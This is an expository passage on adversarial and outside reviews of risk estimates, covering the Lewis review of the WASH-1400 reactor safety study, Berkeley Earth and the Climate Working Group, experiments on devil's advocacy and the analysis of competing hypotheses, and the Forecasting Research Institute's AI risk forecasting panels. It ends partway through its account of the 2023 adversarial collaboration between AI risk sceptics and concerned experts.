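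A fair hearing also requires a reader who is prepared to change course. Israel gave its devil's advocate a permanent office, wide distribution for its reports and a place in senior meetings, but none of this made commanders act. Some might have responded to a rule agreed in advance, such as one requiring the border division to raise its readiness for a few days after a warning based on a specific enemy plan.

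Five reviews are a weak basis for general rules, particularly because these five are famous. Historians and journalists remember reviews that came before a war, the end of a treaty or a raid. A panel that confirms a routine estimate attracts no hearings, so nobody can calculate from cases like these how often outside challenge helps. The selection also leaves out failures that had no rival team, including the agencies' 2002 judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

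The American cases are not independent either. Wolfowitz advised Team B, sat on the Rumsfeld Commission and ordered the Iraq briefing, while Rumsfeld chaired the Commission and received the briefing. Some of what looks like a general feature of rival assessments might come from the way these two men thought. In every case, the reviewers and their instructions, evidence and audience all differed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the outcomes alone which difference mattered most.

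## What happened when outsiders reviewed scientific and engineering risk estimates?

Most people had to take the intelligence reviews on trust for years because the evidence was secret. Engineers and climate scientists publish much more of their evidence, so an outsider with the right skills can check a reviewer's calculations by repeating them. This doesn't prevent bad reviews, but it makes them easier to expose.

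### The chance of a reactor meltdown

In 1957 the US government published an estimate of the damage that a large reactor accident could do. The worst case was alarming, but nobody had a method for working out how likely it was, as Bartel recounts in *WASH-1400* (2016). In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated civilian reactors, began a study to estimate that probability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the Commission managed it day to day. It took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

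The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number. It put a person's yearly chance of dying soon after a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in two million for being killed by lightning. It estimated that other disasters, such as fires, explosions and dam failures, were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. The team thought its accident probabilities might be up to five times too high or too low. The commission acknowledges in a later history of the project that some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe.

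No commercial reactor had melted down, so Rasmussen's team had to build its estimate from the failure rates of parts, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows the possible consequences forward, including whether the emergency cooling starts and whether the building around the reactor holds. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the emergency cooling not starting, and works backward to the combinations of stuck valves, failed pumps and human mistakes that could cause it. The team then multiplied the probabilities along each path to a meltdown and added the results.

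If an accident requires three separate failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one in ten failures of the first part has a cause, such as a fire, that also disables the other two. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing all three is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out backup systems, partly because the builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart.

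### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, thought the study's summary gave a misleading impression of certainty. In March 1977 he asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the older agency in 1975, to have a group that included critics write a new one. The Commission declined but agreed to an independent review, led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

The group was not fully independent. Levine, who had run the study, helped Lewis revise the group's instructions and draw up the list of members. One of the seven members worked for the electricity industry's research institute, another had headed the Commission's research office, and a third took a senior job in that office a month before the group reported. But Lewis and Levine deliberately included people who had criticised the study, people who had praised it and people who had taken no position. Lewis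 told the Commission's chairman that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They were much harder on how Rasmussen's team had applied it. Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, the answer was 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred affected all the rods, it was 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two:

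√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high. The team had no good reason to prefer either average, and the reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred that the team use a range instead of a single number and carry the uncertainty through to the final result.

The Commission's own staff later found a better way to estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed. In 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience, they counted one shutdown system that did not work, discovered during a test at a German reactor, or about 0.0015 failures per reactor-year. If engineers test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when it is needed is roughly 0.0015 × 2/52, or 0.00006, four to five times the study's estimate.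 One incident is weak evidence, but engineers had found and fixed a similar fault at an American plant before it opened.

This error made reactors look safer than they were, but others made them look more dangerous. To smooth its results, the team had increased the probability of each category of radioactive release by 10% of the probability of the categories next to it, which raised the estimated risk. The reviewers called this "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. They also thought the team had probably given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done. But they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed, and they could not rule out that the team had missed an important type of accident.

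The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against one another, so they declined to say whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. They were nevertheless sure that the range around it was too narrow. These conclusions are compatible, because a neglected source of doubt widens the range even when nobody knows in which direction it pushes. Suppose the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5 for the reasons the team considered, and by a separate factor of 10 for reasons it left out. If the two are independent and follow the bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

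exp(√((ln 5)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 17

The best guess stays the same, but the true risk could plausibly be 17 times higher or lower, rather than 5 times. The factor of 10 is invented. Lewis's group said it did not have time to calculate a replacement for the factor of 5.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, disputed that the direction of the error was unknowable, arguing that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error range too small, by a factor of 13. Inside the group, Frank von Hippel of Princeton was more doubtful than his colleagues that anyone could apply the method well enough to be confident that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown. The group printed his reservation in footnotes and did not try to negotiate it away.

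The reviewers could check some claims with simple arithmetic. Rasmussen's team had told critics that if radioactive strontium reached a small river after an accident, its concentration would stay well below the legal limit. Using the team's own figures, the reviewers found that it would be ten times the limit for drinking water. Such checks were harder than they should have been because the report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to search one appendix after another for an explanation. One company said it had found 45 deficiencies in the draft, of which 34 remained in the final version. The reviewers were unimpressed by many of the outside comments and considered some "beneath notice", but they thought Rasmussen's team had become too defensive to recognise the good ones.

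### What the regulator did

In 1975 the Commission had praised the study as an objective and meaningful estimate of the risk. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said the Commission no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie 1979). Staff could still use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The Commission also ordered staff to find out which past decisions had relied on those probabilities.

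The review's most useful result was probably this distinction between relative and absolute risk. A method can rank dangers correctly even if all its probabilities are ten times too low. The study had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important causes of meltdowns, and the reviewers complained that the Commission's research and rules did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the Commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

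The accident supported the reviewers' view of priorities, but gave less support to their view that operators would do more good than the study assumed. It also shows why the width of the study's range mattered. The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so that estimate implied about a 2% chance of at least one meltdown. The chance would have been about 10% at the top of the study's range, where the risk was five times higher, and about 29% with the invented factor of 17. The accident would therefore have been less surprising to a reader who took Lewis's warning seriously than to one who believed the narrow range.

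### A sceptic measures the temperature

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the existing records of global temperature. Several groups had found that the world was warming, but they used only a fraction of the available weather stations, many of which stood in growing cities or next to buildings and car parks. They also adjusted the data when a station was moved or given a new thermometer. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to start again from the raw measurements.

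The project's first phase cost a little over $600,000. The largest private donor was a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist who had paid for campaigns against climate policy. Other money came from a fund Bill Gates had set up and from a government laboratory. The team included Saul Perlmutter, who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2011, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had become a critic of the mainstream view.

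Berkeley Earth used more than 36,000 stations, about five times as many as earlier groups, and mostly avoided adjusting their records by hand. Suppose a station moved from a valley to a cooler hilltop in 1960 and its readings dropped by a degree. Earlier groups would estimate the size of the drop and correct for it. Berkeley Earth would split the record in two and treat the halves as different stations, so each showed only how temperatures changed at one site. A statistical model then found the regional temperatures that best fitted all the fragments, giving less weight to fragments that disagreed erratically with their neighbours. The team also compared well-placed stations with badly placed ones, and all stations with those far from cities.

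In October 2011 the Berkeley Earth team announced that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, almost exactly what the earlier groups had found. Cities and badly placed stations made little difference to the trend. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, a blogger who had led a survey of badly placed stations, had promised to accept whatever the project found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results appeared, he objected to the period the team had analysed and to the release of the papers before peer review. The second objection was fair, but the team had already put its data and code online, so other people could run the analysis themselves.

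In 2011 Muller accepted that the warming was real and that earlier estimates of it had been right. In July 2012 he wrote in the *New York Times* that humans were almost entirely the cause, and called himself "a converted skeptic". His team had weaker evidence for this second conclusion. It had shown that carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions together matched the shape of the temperature curve well, but this did not rule out every other explanation. Curry declined to put her name on the paper reporting this match. Other scientists had stronger evidence for his conclusion, from the physics of the atmosphere and the pattern of warming at different heights.

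Muller's result is more persuasive because he had expected something else, just as a panel of hawks is most informative when it endorses the official estimate. But Berkeley Earth relied on the same historical thermometers as earlier groups. It could show that the warming didn't come from how those groups chose or adjusted stations, but it could not have detected an error that all the thermometers shared.

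### From a climate red team to the Climate Working Group

In a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article, the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a "red team" for climate science. A red team of scientists would criticise an official climate assessment, a "blue team" would answer, and a commission would run the exchange and hold public hearings. Scott Pruitt, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, liked the idea, but the White House stopped it. Many climate scientists objected that their field already had peer review and that a staged debate would give a small minority half the time.

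Eight years later the Energy Department commissioned the Climate Working Group, which resembled the red team but lacked the rest of Koonin's design. Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked its five members shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 people working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The members were Koonin, Curry, John Christy, Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick, all known critics of the mainstream view, which made the group as one-sided as Team B.

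In their July 2025 report, the five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that climate models tend to exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase, and that warming will probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe. Lee Zeldin, by then head of the Environmental Protection Agency, cited the report to justify a plan to repeal the "endangerment finding", the scientific determination on which federal limits on greenhouse gases rest (International District Energy Association, 2026). He announced the plan on the day the report came out, before any outside scientist could reply.

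Wright defended the group by arguing that official assessments had left out legitimate disagreement and that the public deserved to hear it. The department also invited comments on the report, and by early September more than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, had sent in over 400 pages. They went through the report chapter by chapter and accused its authors of selecting evidence and misrepresenting the studies they cited. Zeke Hausfather, who works with Berkeley Earth, had found with colleagues in a 2019 paper that past climate models predicted warming well. He complained that the report's five authors had ignored this finding and used one figure from the paper's supplement to cast doubt on models.

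The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a separate assessment on 17 September. Their committee examined the evidence gathered since the 2009 endangerment finding and concluded that the finding was accurate and that the case for it had grown stronger. It did not try to rebut the five authors point by point. Defenders of the group could reply, as Moynihan had about Team B, that a panel of mainstream scientists is predictable too. That is a reason to give more weight to specific criticisms such as Hausfather's, which readers can check by reading his paper.

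### The court case

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires many government advisory panels to meet openly and include a fair balance of views. The department argued that the law did not apply because the group had only exchanged facts or information with an official. It also said the case was moot because it had disbanded the group soon after the suit began.

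Judge William Young rejected the first argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). But he refused a preliminary injunction because he did not find that the group's work had caused irreparable harm, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2025). The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the group had broken the law, E&E News reported. Young ordered the release of the group's records, and these indicated that it had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive. In January 2026 he ordered the government to name the federal employees who had commented on the report.

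Judge Young entered judgment on 30 January. As summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the law had applied to the group, the release of records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information, and the Environmental Protection Agency was no longer a defendant. Young ruled on how the department had run the group and did not rule on the climate science.

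### Why the reviews turned out differently

The Lewis group was an advisory committee under the same 1972 law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the president's budget office before creating it, as the law required, and published its instructions and membership. Obeying the law pushed the Commission towards a mixed panel, though it did not make the members impartial. Wright chose people who agreed with one another, and secrecy kept outsiders from objecting to the choice until the report was finished.

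Balance cannot be the whole explanation, because Berkeley Earth began with a sceptic and took money from people who would have welcomed a different answer. Curry served on both the Berkeley team and the Climate Working Group. The two projects also differed in how much freedom their members had. Muller's team described its approach in public before it had results and applied the same procedure to every station. It could still have made biased statistical choices, but it could not easily have steered a numerical result like a temperature trend without leaving traces in the published code. The Climate Working Group reviewed a huge literature on models, weather, crops and economics. Its members had to decide at every step which studies to mention and how much weight to give them, and they had not committed to a rule for this in advance.

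Lewis's group also relied heavily on judgment, but its instructions allowed it to praise as well as criticize. It endorsed the method but rejected many of the calculations. Where its members lacked expertise, as on human error, they said so and consulted specialists.

Because the evidence was published, outside volunteers could do part of the work of the missing blue team in 2025. Dessler and Kopp's volunteers produced a detailed reply in about five weeks, and they needed neither security clearances nor the department's permission. But the department had disbanded the panel by the time the National Academies reported, so no official group remained to answer the criticism or correct the text. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, had sent the Lewis report to everyone known to have received WASH-1400, its own embarrassing study, and ordered that it accompany every later copy of the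 study.

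## What do experiments show about organised disagreement?

Unlike organisers of real reviews, experimenters can hold most things constant by giving many groups the same problem and randomly choosing which groups must argue. Management researchers and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with students.

### Arguing compared with agreeing

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students read about a company and recommend a strategy. In some groups, half the members proposed a plan and the other half attacked it as devil's advocates. Other groups used "dialectical inquiry", in which the critics also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. The rest discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of debating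 groups above those of the consensus groups, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again.

The judges rated the quality of reasoning. Nobody carried out the strategies, so we don't know which would have made money. The ratings may also have favoured dialectical inquiry, because a group that has to attack assumptions must write them down, and the judges could give marks only for what was written.

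Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared groups' recommendations and assumptions with those of their average member. The groups that argued did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not, so by this measure it is unclear whether the consensus groups gained anything from meeting.

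Researchers have not agreed on which form of argument is better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, studied 25 groups doing a planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, though the groups took longer. In the business game used in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry left companies better placed for the long term than either alternative, and the players also liked it best. Each condition had so few groups that some of these reversals may be due to chance.

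In a 1990 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), Charles Schwenk found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not (reported in De Dreu and Weingart, 2003). Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past studies had compared the techniques with expert-based approaches that involved no conflict. That standard is fairly easy to beat, since someone who hears a recommendation and a criticism has more information than someone who hears only the recommendation.

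Some of the early experiments used tasks with right answers. Participants learned to predict a number from several imperfect clues, and the experimenters checked their predictions. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, called the findings from this kind of task equivocal and suspected that the order in which participants received the material had affected the results. The evidence for organised argument is therefore stronger in experiments where judges rated a plan than in those where experimenters scored a prediction.

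Devil's advocacy did help with another kind of problem that has a right answer. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, each member of a team held a clue that the others lacked, and the team could identify the best option only by combining the clues. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that held free discussions, but had more personal conflict. The teams in this experiment collectively had all the information they needed, unlike the specialists who argued about Soviet missile accuracy in 1976.

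### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. In *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she writes that people ask a colleague to pretend to disagree because they want the benefits of dissent without the ill feeling it causes. In experiments she and her colleagues published in 2001, participants heard the same scripted arguments from a sincere dissenter and from a devil's advocate.

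In one experiment, researchers recorded and classified people's thoughts, and found that those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more reasons for the view they already held. Another experiment compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the group, and one known to believe the assigned position. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people proposed to a problem, the sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than all three. The devil's advocate label made even a believer's argument less effective, so an organisation that gives its real critics this title may be weakening them.

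Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. When a colleague who has seen the same facts sincerely disagrees, listeners also have to consider whether they have missed something. But they can easily explain a devil's advocate's disagreement by the assigned role, and the officers of Israel's devil's advocate unit had the same handicap. After the exercise, the group may also stop worrying about the objections because it feels it has dealt with them.

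Some of that extra confidence could be reasonable, since surviving a capable critic's objections is some evidence for a view. But this cannot explain the difference in Nemeth's experiments, because the objections were the same in both conditions.

Her results seem to conflict with Schwenk's. Varol (2018), summarising the research for general readers, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate produced hardly more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A critic who attacks a plan can help the planners repair it without leading anyone to think of a different plan. Neither result shows which method would produce a more accurate estimate of risk.

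Readers of real intelligence reports cannot always tell whether analysts really disagree or are only using a technique. Artner and colleagues reviewed 29 CIA papers from two weeks in July 2014 and found one that set a Team A against a Team B without explaining which was the case.

### Four tribes and twelve clues

Intelligence agencies have put more effort into methods that an analyst can use alone. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer designed to stop people from looking only for evidence that confirms what they already think. The analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each hypothesis. She then adds up only the marks against each hypothesis and picks the one with the fewest.

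Agencies adopted such methods long before anyone had tested them properly. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant experiments. A military college reported in 2000 that structured hypothesis testing had markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and made little difference in another. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported in 2005 that writing out scenarios made predictions less accurate. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people with no professional experience of analysis. The study had 24 participants, about six in each of four conditions.

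In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a stronger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, first received a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 clues about him, such as the languages he spoke, and knew each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of its members who fitted each clue. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the clues as independent.

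| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after 12 clues |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The correct answer was that the man was most likely a Conda. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH (36%) chose it, as did eight of the 24 others who answered (33%). Guessing would have produced 25%. The samples are too small to show that ACH makes no difference, since the data would fit anything from a fall of about 24 percentage points in correct answers to a rise of about 29. ACH had clearer effects on how analysts worked. In the next table, the effect size, phi, is 0 when the method makes no difference and 1 or −1 when it accounts for the whole difference.

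| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 0.48 |
| Checked whether the answer depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.60 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | −0.43 |
| Scored the clues consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 | −0.50 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 | −0.42 |

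The analysts who used ACH did several things that a good analyst should do, but the method also led them away from the population shares, which its grid has no place for, and this hurt their judgments. Dividing each probability by the tribe's population share shows that the 12 clues fitted the Acanda and the Conda about equally well. The Conda were the better answer because there were six times as many of them.

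Arguably, the task was unfair to ACH, since population shares would matter less if the tribes were the same size. The comparison group was also similar to the ACH group, because 16 of its 25 members drew a grid without being told to. Most people in the ACH group broke the method's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Only five followed it, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Those 19 were probably right to do so, because under the official rule a hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against it loses to one with nothing in its favour and one weak point against it.

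Real evidence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They asked 227 Canadian graduates whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely" and came from informants with different reliability grades. Participants had first assigned a probability to each term, so the researchers could check whether participants' conclusions followed from their own assumptions. The ACH group did no better than the group without a technique. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment by Martha Whitesmith that used a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. She found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

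*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) covers six experiments and concludes that the method has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. Mandel worked on several of these experiments, so the evidence comes from a small group of researchers, but Whitesmith's result is consistent with the review's conclusion.

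In 2018, Chang, Berdini and colleagues made the broader criticism that agencies cannot know whether structured techniques improve analysis without a reliable way to tell when a technique has overcorrected. A technique that reduces overconfidence can cause underconfidence, or the other way round. If analysts are already too cautious, telling them to question everything will make their estimates worse. An organisation has to score its estimates to find out whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident.

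Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values structured techniques mainly because they leave a record that other people can check, even if the gains in accuracy are modest. The tribes experiment gives this argument mixed support. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that their own grid did not support, so a reader who trusted the grid as an account of their reasoning would have been misled. But a reviewer who compared the grid with the conclusion could have caught the mismatch.

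### Why averaging works, and when it doesn't

A simpler way to use several people is to ask each one separately for an estimate and take the average. Suppose a base has 100 missiles and four analysts estimate 80, 95, 110 and 130. Their estimates are off by about 16 on average, but the mean of the four is 104, which is off by only 4. The mean is closer because the low estimates partly offset the high ones.

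Now suppose the base also has 20 decoys that look like missiles in every photograph. All four estimates rise by 20, and so does the average. If each analyst has a random error of typically 30 missiles, and everyone shares an additional error of 20, the typical error of an average of *n* estimates is

√(20² + 30²/*n*)

Only the second term shrinks as more people join.

| Number of analysts | Typical error with no shared error | Typical error with a shared error of 20 |
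|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 25 |
| 25 | 6 | 21 |
| 100 | 3 | 20 |

A hundred analysts who are all fooled by the decoys are hardly more accurate than 25. Finding people with a different bias would help much more. If two analysts tend to be 20 too high and two tend to be 20 too low, these biases cancel, and the average of the four has a typical error of 15, which is smaller than that of a hundred analysts who share a bias.

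The best argument for putting people with opposing views on a panel is that averaging their estimates can cancel their errors, but this works only if the errors point in opposite directions. In the dispute over Soviet missile accuracy, both sides thought the missiles were more accurate than they were, so averaging could not have cancelled the error.

The tribes experiment shows both the value of averaging and how easily people can exaggerate it. The analysts also gave a probability for each of the four tribes, and these added up to about 165% on average instead of 100%. The typical analyst missed the correct probabilities by 23 percentage points. Adjusting each person's figures to total 100% reduced the error to 15 points, and averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. However, giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, and copying the population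 shares an error of 9.5. Much of the improvement came from removing wild guesses. The average did contain some knowledge, because it ranked the tribes more accurately as more analysts were included, which does not happen with random numbers.

A technique can also lead everyone to make the same error. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. The average of the earlier estimates was more accurate than the average of the later ones, and the difference grew as more people were included. This would be expected if ACH had replaced some of their separate mistakes with a shared one. Users also tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as independent, even more so when the experimenters made the overlap obvious.

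Discussion can also lead people to share errors, because they adjust to what they hear. A panel can avoid this by having its members write down their estimates before they meet. Arguing afterwards may still bring out facts that only one member knows. Cherne's rules kept the two sides of the 1976 exercise apart until they had finished their drafts, but the members of Team B agreed on their main criticisms at their first meeting.

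### From student groups to expert panels

Most of these experiments took a few hours. The participants had no reputation at stake and received all the evidence in a short document. A panel on nuclear safety or AI risk may work for months, choose its own evidence and include people who have defended their positions in public for years. Their experience may help them spot weak arguments, but their public record makes it harder for them to change their minds.

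Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with fast-advancing middle managers, who are closer to the real setting, and again found that groups that argued made better decisions than consensus groups. The results from working teams are more mixed. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) found that conflict in top management teams had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on how willingly people accepted them. De Dreu and Weingart found in a meta-analysis that teams with more disagreement about their work generally performed worse, but they also cite experiments in which teams decided better when members had disagreed before the discussion. The two findings are compatible, because a team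 that is already failing has more to argue about, while an experimenter can assign disagreement at random.

Dhami and colleagues think their simple task should, if anything, have favoured ACH. They see no reason why a method that fails with 12 clean clues would succeed with thousands of unreliable ones. But people can keep track of 12 clues without much help, and a grid might be more useful when there is too much evidence to remember. This is only a possibility, though agencies have trained analysts for years as if it were established.

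Evidence from inside the agencies is also hard to interpret. Other researchers reported that an internal prediction market, in which analysts trade on future events, had beaten traditional analysis. Mandel (2019) advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of this result. He had no obvious reason to want the market to fail, since he had recommended that agencies look closely at ways of pooling judgments.

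The gap will be hard to close with the same kind of experiment, because it would take more expert panels than anyone is going to convene. Suppose ordinary panels reach the right answer half the time and panels with a built-in opponent do so 70% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large an improvement, a researcher would need about 90 panels of each kind, each working for several months on the same question.

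It is more practical to ask a few panels for many forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, and to score them all. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), a proposal for US analysts, recommends bringing forecasting and structured techniques closer together. Agencies that did this could find out which techniques improve their own analysts' forecasts. They would still have to be careful with the statistics, because a hundred forecasts from one panel can all contain the same mistake.

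## What happens when AI sceptics and worried experts forecast together?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has been asking panels for scoreable forecasts about AI since 2022. The panels bring together people who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and they produce alternative assessments of AI risk outside the companies that build the models.

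### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate at predicting events up to two years ahead. The rest specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or extreme risks in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online with people of their own type. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the combined groups argued and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on 59 questions.

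FRI could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions it rewarded people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants.

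People who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This may not be a reason to trust the lower estimates more, because superforecasters did better on this measure by being better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the specialists' forecasts.

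The specialists were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the specialists who stayed may have cared more about the subject than those who left.

The forecasts may also depend on how the question is asked. When FRI surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of rare events. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before, but the tournament did not test this.

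Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human abilities would give the same pattern of forecasts, biased or not.

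### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers thought the tournament was a poor test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, split with a dozen other questions, was not enough. FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look for evidence that both sides agree would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

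FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom FRI expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

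FRI had therefore picked both camps for their views, much as the organisers of the 1976 exercise picked Team B, but it gave each camp capable opponents and told readers how it had chosen them. Because of this selection, the panel's average is a poor estimate of the risk. The average also depends heavily on the method used to calculate it, and Rasmussen's team had faced the same kind of choice with its control rods. At the end of the project, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The ordinary average of those figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, gives 1.7%.

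The sceptics began by reading arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them later questioned AI experts in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

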